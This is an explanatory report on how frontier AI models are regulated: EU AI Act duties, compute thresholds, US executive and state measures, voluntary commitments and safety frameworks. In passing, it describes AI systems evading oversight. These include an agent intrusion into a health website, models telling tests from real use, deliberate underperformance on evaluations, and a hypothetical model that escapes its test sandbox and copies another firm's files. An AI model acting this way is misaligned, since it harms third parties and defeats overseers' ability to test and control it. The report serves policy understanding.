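# Regulation of frontier AI models before and after 2023: EU rules, safety institute evaluations and US state laws

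## What is a frontier AI model, and what would it mean to regulate one?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier AI regulation means the laws and official practices aimed at the few companies able to build such models. Almost none existed before 2023. As of early December 2026, the European Union has enforceable duties, California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes, and several governments run institutes that test new models. According to a law firm's summary, Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country and propose a new regulator to enforce them.

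People use the word "frontier" in two ways. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, so the group keeps changing. A foundation model takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then be used in many different applications. The report's examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

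In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies made an early case for special rules. They define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to be taken before anyone knows what the model can do. Under their definition, the best model of a harmless generation would not be a frontier model, whereas on the Californian reading there is always a frontier.

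EU law calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model). The company responsible for the model is the "provider", while US state laws use the term "developer".

### How developers build, test and use a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense quantity of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model usually trains by predicting the next fragment of a text, and when it errs, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that nobody set out to teach it. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds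 of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In post-training, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. An AI agent is a system that can also use tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Frontier rules apply mainly to the model and its developer. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 compliance guide in the National Law Review, notes that a business does not automatically take on a developer's duties under New York's law by buying an ordinary AI application.

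Developers test between rounds of post-training and again before release. They check what the model can do, such as find a flaw in software or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and whether users can get around its refusals with carefully worded prompts. These tests only sample a model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance on tests and behaviour in real use, and they report that models have become better at distinguishing the two. Abilities also grow after release. Early users of language models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning markedly improved the answers, and Anderljung and colleagues list other techniques, including fine-tuning and access to tools, that can add capabilities no pre-release test covered.

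Developers usually use a finished model inside the company before releasing it to the public. Outsiders know little about this stage, called internal use or internal deployment, yet a model can do harm or be stolen without ever being released. Developers release models in one of two forms. Customers use a closed-weight model by sending requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or switch the service off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which benefits researchers and smaller firms, but nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Weights that a developer tries to restrict can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several public websites.

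### Why lawmakers treat a few models separately

Most rules on AI attach to a use, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this leaves part of the danger uncovered. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, in a model that already serves customers whom no sector regulator oversees. Developers cannot reliably stop determined users from misusing a model. And capabilities spread: training is expensive, but running a trained model is cheap, so far more people can misuse one than can build one. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA and the outputs of an OpenAI model. (Later research suggested that the copy fell short of the original, which is a fair caution about how fast the frontier itself leaks.)

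This argument depends on generality, so it excludes some dangerous software. Researchers once used a specialised drug-discovery system to search for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such narrow tools to targeted rules, since their makers can foresee the harm. Bommasani and colleagues add a test that favours regulatory restraint. They say policymakers should consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what society already tolerates from search engines and other older technology.

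Three severe risks dominate the debate, and all of them appear in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles.

- Weapons assistance: a model could coach a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not exclude this, though it remains unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds amateurs back.
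- Cyberattack: a model could find flaws in software and exploit them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, count this among the formerly hypothetical risks that are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without authorisation.
- Loss of human control: AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, on evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. The Australian announcement of November 2026 came alongside a government review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website. That falls far short of the definition, but it is no longer a thought experiment either.

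### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A rule has to define whom it covers before anyone can say how dangerous a given model is. Lawmakers have mostly based that definition on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 A100s a little over five weeks at that speed. New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips about a year.

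Training compute is a practical measure for regulators to use. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws, and lower error tends to bring broader abilities. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and cloud companies can confirm the figure without learning developers' secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. EU lawmakers also reasoned in *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only once it is on the market, while the amount of computation is "one of the relevant approximations" available sooner.

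Compute is a loose approximation of a model's danger because it predicts capability imperfectly, capability predicts danger imperfectly, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler would use compute as an "initial filter". They argue that crossing a compute threshold should oblige a company to notify the authorities, test the model and study its risks, and that the results should then decide which safeguards the model needs.

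### The regulatory tools

Disclosure is the least demanding form of regulation. California requires large developers to report critical incidents and to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and handle severe risks (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that the companies hold most of the expertise and little evidence is public, so a law that produces evidence now makes better laws possible later.

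Mandatory risk management goes further than disclosure because it governs conduct. A company that honestly reports poor precautions can satisfy a pure disclosure rule, but it would break a duty to assess and reduce risk, such as the one the EU AI Act places on providers of models above its compute threshold.

Neither tool shows an authority whether the company's account is true, so someone outside the company has to check. Outside testers examine the model, while auditors compare the company's conduct with its promises or legal obligations. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside the companies, with tests before both internal and external deployment.

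Under a licensing regime, a company may not proceed without permission. Airlines, drug makers and banks already operate under such rules. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one, and they compare the development licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before its first test flight. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which has not become law, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

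Under a liability rule, a developer pays after its model injures someone, and the prospect of paying should make the developer careful. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Courts can apply such a rule even if no regulator understood the model beforehand. But no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

The last tool is the power to block a model's release or order it off the market. Its reach depends on the conditions attached. Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the rules, has circulated a draft federal bill with a deliberately narrow version of this power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people,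 or of damage exceeding $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

How many of these tools a government should use depends largely on how one resolves what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who think self-regulation is insufficient, warn that hasty rules could be badly designed and hard to change, and could burden safety research and strengthen incumbents. Hashim and colleagues worry instead about delay. They call the SAFE draft the strongest of the current bills but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

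### Six questions for any regime

The regulatory gap is the difference between what a frontier model can do and what public authorities can learn, require, check, stop and punish. Six questions make it possible to measure this gap for any regime. Each applies both before and after a model goes on sale, because a law can strictly regulate a product on sale without covering the same model a month earlier.

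| Question | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Does an authority know that the model exists? | Must the developer tell anyone when it trains the model or puts it to internal use? | Can the authority tell which versions are in circulation? |
| Must the developer assess and reduce risk? | Must it do so before its own staff use the model, or only before launch? | Must it reassess when new tools or fine-tuning add abilities? |
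| Does an outsider check? | Does anyone independent test the model and its safeguards? | Does an auditor compare the developer's conduct with its promises? |
| Must the developer report incidents? | Do events in training and internal use count? | How soon must the report arrive, and who receives it? |
| Can an authority stop the model? | Can it delay a launch or halt internal use? | Can it order a withdrawal? |
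| Is there a penalty? | Does it apply to a skipped or false assessment? | Is it large enough to matter to the company? |

A regime can still be bad even if the answer to all six questions is yes, because its duties may be pointless or its regulator may lack the staff to use its powers. Someone who thinks the risks are small will be content with a regime for which several of the answers are no.

Suppose an invented company, Brightwater, starts training a model named Plover on 1 February, using 50,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. Training passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day and 10^26 on the twenty-fourth, and ends after sixty days at about 2.6 × 10^26. Brightwater's engineers use Plover from April. In May, during a test of its hacking skills, Plover gets out of its sealed test environment and copies files from another firm's server. Brightwater repairs the environment and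 carries on. It launches Plover as a paid online service in September. In November a customer finds a prompt that gets past the filters and obtains laboratory advice on a dangerous pathogen.

A law could impose only one duty, to file a truthful report on launch day, with a fine for breaking it. Under that law, the authority learns of Plover in September, seven months after training began. Brightwater has to describe its precautions but need not take any, and nobody checks the description. The May break-in and the November misuse go unreported, no official can stop the service, and the fine applies only to a late or false report.

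Adding a duty to report incidents involving released models would reveal what happened in November but not what happened in May. A release licence would require an official to review Plover before September. Brightwater's engineers would still have used it for five months by then, and the official would learn about the events of May only if the application form required Brightwater to disclose them. A power of withdrawal would let the authority end the service in November. If Brightwater had instead posted the weights for download, the authority could have them removed from the company's website but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

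## What constrained frontier models before binding rules arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By its own account, it had finished training the model in August 2022, so its staff had already worked with it for about seven months. Some members of the public had also used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, open to testers since February, ran on the model, which Microsoft revealed only on launch day. No American or European law required either company to tell an authority any of this. OpenAI voluntarily recruited outside experts to probe the model for dangerous abilities, but it kept the model's size and training compute secret.

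Developers of frontier models were already subject to general law. Statutes on data protection, consumer protection and copyright apply to anyone who handles personal data, sells a service or copies a book, whatever technology they use.

### What general law could reach

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante was also concerned that OpenAI might be using personal data unlawfully and that it had no system for keeping children off the service. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows an authority to impose a temporary limit like this. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for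 users in Italy. Bing, which used the same model, stayed available there because the order covered only OpenAI's handling of data.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023) listed conditions for the service's return, which concerned data and age. OpenAI had to explain how ChatGPT used personal data and choose a valid legal ground for training on it. It had to let people correct or erase false statements that ChatGPT generated about them, whether or not they used the service. It also had to ask users' ages at once and introduce proper age verification by the end of September. ChatGPT came back at the end of April. The GDPR would not have given the Garante grounds to keep GPT-4 off the market for a dangerous capability, such as being able to design a nerve agent, even if OpenAI's testers had found one.

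The formal penalty fared worse than the emergency order. In November 2024, nineteen months after that order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but in March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened sanction proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge found no legal basis for treating those violations differently and held that the Garante should have handed the pending case to Ireland. According to PPC Land (2026), the court did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

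That was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the public launch of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The article still credits regulators with securing changes without a fine. After talks with the Irish authority, Meta put off training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. X agreed to stop using such posts to train the Grok chatbot after the same authority took it to court. Data protection law could change a product within weeks, but only if the problem was personal data.

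In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 March 2023 an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked it to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI that July, asking about data security and false statements about real people, but GPT-4 stayed on sale. Consumer protection law suits cases where a company misleads or injures its customers. It does not require companies to test models for dangerous abilities before launch, and most victims of a weapon built with a model's help would not be customers.

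Copyright law applies to the data used to train a model and to any protected text the model reproduces. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over both in December 2023, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. But copyright law does not limit dangerous capabilities, so a model trained entirely on licensed text could still write effective malware.

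### A European draft about uses and Chinese rules about content

The European Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before GPT-4, but the proposal was not yet law when GPT-4 was released and had no category for such a model. The Commission based the draft on product safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It required risk management, documentation and human oversight for uses it classed as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Chatbot providers would have had to tell users they were talking to a machine. Most other software faced no new duties.

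The draft AI Act classified systems by "intended purpose", the use specified by the provider, but GPT-4 has no particular purpose. A firm that turned it into a tool for ranking CVs would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for a model it had not trained and could not inspect. OpenAI, which could change the model, would have had almost no obligations. This gap seemed smaller in 2021, when few products relied on general models. Parliament and the member states added general-purpose models to the Act during the negotiations that followed.

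China had binding rules within five months of GPT-4's launch. In July 2023, seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August. Providers had to obtain training data lawfully, label synthetic images and video, uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that the state prohibits. If illegal content appeared, they had to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Any service able to sway public opinion needed a security assessment and had to register its algorithm. In practice this worked much like a licence. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had cleared it. Officials could also inspect a provider, demand details of its training data and suspend the service.

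No Western government had powers over a chatbot's release comparable to China's. But the Chinese measures covered only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a model and use it internally without triggering them. They dealt with political and social content, not bioweapons or loss of control. They never applied to GPT-4, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

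### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, covering weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

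The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released. The text named GPT-4 as one of those existing models, so the commitments did not cover it.

Companies faced no penalty for breaking their voluntary commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

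The low figure for weight security is better evidence that outsiders could not verify the promise than that companies broke it. Companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and some signatories largely do not develop models, so a zero may mean that a company disclosed nothing or that the promise barely applied to it. Wang and colleagues add that public information does not show whether the higher scores reflect anything companies would not have done anyway.

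### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (CNAS, 2023).

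Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Such a cluster running at full capacity would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

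Developers had to describe planned and ongoing training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of their red-team tests. A government would therefore learn of a model before it existed, which was new. But developers only had to report. Even if test results were alarming, the section did not allow the Secretary to stop a launch. The requirements were also narrow in scope. Covington (2023), a law firm, expected that they might not affect most AI systems. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, so the requirements would not have covered it either.

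Biden acted without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War–era law on the president's powers to ensure the nation's defence. Opponents objected that Congress had meant the Act for military supply, not for supervising software. Wilfully refusing to supply information under the Act is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, but the prison term might deter an executive.

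The Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The order was the only federal measure backed by a penalty. The White House commitments remained in place after the revocation, but nobody could enforce them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the same week that Biden signed his order. The British and American governments set up their testing institutes around the same time. At the summit, four leading developers agreed to open their models for testing before release, but the agreement provided no remedy if they failed to do so. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly (2024).

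The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most demanding text of the period, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, a company that could not reduce the risk would not develop or deploy the model.

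Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the company chooses the thresholds, assesses its own model against them and decides whether its precautions are sufficient. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments, three of them in passages that give governments a role. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the British announcement and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

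The Seoul commitments did get companies to put their safety policies in writing. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found three developers whose published commitments contained the promised elements. The following year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria that drew on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More damagingly, they found that the wording is often too vague to predict what a company would decide, or to establish afterwards whether it kept its commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, applied the February deadline more strictly and reported that most signatories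 had fallen short on at least part of the promise.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model, without the usual model card, a document that reports safety information. Fortune (2025) argued that this broke the White House pledge to publish reports on major releases. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments too (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model, though by Google's own account the institute received it only after the release.

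The text does not make clear who was right, and no judge or regulator had the authority to decide. Companies must assess risks before deployment, but they only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text sets no date for publishing results about a particular model.

### The 2023 argument over special rules

Anderljung and colleagues published their case for frontier regulation in the same month as the White House commitments. They wanted work on standards to begin because nobody had a reliable set of tests for dangerous abilities. They argued that regulators would also need information, through registration, mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The standards would then have to be enforced by fines, public naming of offenders or licences.

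Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing should cover development as well as release. This argument has held up well, since a licence required only for release would miss internal use, stolen weights and any model that a company never intends to sell. But they did not propose licences for the models of 2023, because they thought licensing might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

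Critics doubted both the paper's premise and its remedy. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that lawmakers should regulate how AI is used, because nobody can make a general tool safe against every user. He also argued that restricting the most capable models to a few approved companies would give those companies enormous power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing would become unenforceable as training became cheaper, and that in a market of two or three licensed models, each model's flaws would spread to everything built on it. Others suspected that incumbents wanted a barrier against competitors, and the presence of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft staff among the paper's contributors did little to ease that suspicion.

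Both camps started from the observation that capabilities spread. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that precautions must come before release, because nobody can recall a model afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that control at the source would fail and that society should strengthen its defences against misuse. The choice between these approaches depends on how long the most dangerous abilities stay confined to a few expensive models. If those abilities spread within two months rather than two years, a licence would be mostly paperwork, because it would leave little time to prepare defences.

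The critics could also point to the limited evidence of severe risk. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. That was a fair reason to hesitate in 2023, but the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 have weakened it. The worry about concentrated power does not depend on that evidence, and it came up again in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

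### The six questions in 2023

The middle column below shows the answers to the six questions for GPT-4 on its release day. The right-hand column shows what American and international measures from the following months added for a more powerful successor.

| Question | GPT-4, March 2023 | Added by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Does an authority know that the model exists? | Only from the public announcement | A US duty to report training above 10^26 FLOP, due to start in early 2024 |
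| Must the developer assess and reduce risk? | Only risks to personal data, under the GDPR | Promises from 15 companies to red-team their models |
| Does an outsider check? | Only testers whom OpenAI chose | A promise by four developers to give governments access before release |
| Must the developer report incidents? | Only breaches of personal data | Nothing specific; the US order covered test results |
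| Can an authority stop the model? | A privacy authority could halt the processing of personal data | Nothing |
| Is there a penalty? | GDPR fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, for data violations | A small fine or prison for withholding information from the US government |

Suppose Brightwater, the invented company, had signed the voluntary commitments and begun training Plover in February 2024, while the American order was in force. It would have told the Department of Commerce about the training run before it began. After the May break-in, it would have had to give the department the results of its hacking test, but not report the break-in itself. If the copied files held Europeans' personal data, the firm that lost them might have had to notify a privacy authority. Brightwater could have launched Plover in September without anyone's permission, and it would have had no legal duty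 to report the pathogen advice in November. By the end of January 2025, it could have started training Plover's successor without telling the department.

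## What does the EU AI Act require of the most capable models?

The European Union's binding safety duties for providers of frontier models, the first of their kind in the West, took effect on 2 August 2025. A provider must notify the European Commission of such a model, test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act set out these duties in a few pages, and a forty-page chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can fulfil them.

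### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 draft based its requirements on how AI was used, so it largely missed models with no particular use. France chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, in the first half of 2022. To close this gap, it proposed applying some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. The Council agreed a softer version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Under that version, the Commission would decide later how the rules should apply, and a provider could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

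In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for all providers of foundation models. They would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a model, regardless of how customers later used it, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

That autumn the negotiators moved towards a two-tier compromise that would place the heavier duties only on the strongest models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and a negotiating meeting broke up early. The three governments then circulated a joint paper arguing that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the underlying technology, and that untested legal norms would hold back European companies. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation",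 under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, with no sanctions at first. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against duties on models. Parliament's negotiators replied that the proposal would shift the burden onto the smaller firms that build on the models.

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every GPAI provider must meet documentation and copyright duties, but only providers of the most capable models must also manage risk. The three governments' joint paper would have replaced binding duties with codes. Under the Act, a company may instead use a code to show that it meets a binding duty. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

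### Classification, notification and rebuttal

These obligations apply only to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. There are exceptions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions, but it is not a GPAI model if it can only do transcription well. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

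Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can change this threshold by secondary legislation, without going through the full legislative process.

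*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the compute before a large training run starts and to report the figure to two significant digits, along with their method. It can therefore learn of a model before training begins, as the American government could under Biden's order, which set a threshold ten times higher.

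A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception, for example by submitting actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model will be less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, more models just above 10^25 FLOP should be able to leave the category this way as the leading models improve.

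The Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should weigh:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- benchmark results, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
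- its reach, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The criteria in Annex XIII let the Commission designate a small, unusually capable model that falls below the compute threshold. Because no formula combines these criteria, providers are less certain whether a model will be designated.

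### What every provider owes, and what systemic risk adds

Article 53 applies to every GPAI provider. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the EU market.

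Providers that release a model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties and do not need a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights do not show what that data was. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act does not ban publishing such a model's weights, but the publisher must still manage the risk.

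Article 55 adds four duties for systemic risk, which the European Commission summarises in its answers to companies:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion and theft

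The Act requires providers of these models to mitigate risks as well as disclose information. But Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, what level of risk is acceptable, or how many days "undue delay" allows. The negotiators left those details to the Code of Practice.

### One model's path through the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. The nine independent experts who led the drafting include Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 case for frontier regulation. To see how the chapter works, suppose that Brightwater, the invented company, has signed the Code and plans to sell its model Plover in the EU.

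Brightwater reserves its chips on 12 January 2026 and calculates that training Plover will take 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It notifies the Commission on 26 January, the last day allowed, and starts training on 1 February.

**Framework.** By 23 February, four weeks after notifying, Brightwater must approve a safety framework, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In it, Brightwater must explain when it will test Plover during development, what levels of risk it recognises, which safeguards each level requires and who in the company is responsible. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached, which gives the Office some warning of riskier models.

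Brightwater runs lighter tests at the points it has chosen. It might run one on 24 February, when training passes 10^26 FLOP. If a result is worrying, it must investigate further. It can leave the full assessment until shortly before launch, even though engineers start using Plover in April.

**Risk identification.** The full assessment begins with a list of risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Brightwater must then consider whether Plover poses other systemic risks, for instance to privacy, public mental health or democratic processes. This second list leaves much to the company's judgement, as digital-rights groups objected during the drafting. Brightwater may conclude that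 Plover poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must assess the risk from biological weapons. For each risk it identifies, Brightwater writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

**Analysis.** Brightwater now gathers evidence on each scenario. It reviews research and past incidents, tests the model, traces the path from capability to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code's strictest requirements here are for the tests. Testers must draw out Plover's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, with comparable tools and fine-tuning. They must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. The Code gives twenty business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must normally take part. The final estimate can be much less precise than the tests, since the Code accepts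 a verbal score such as "moderate".

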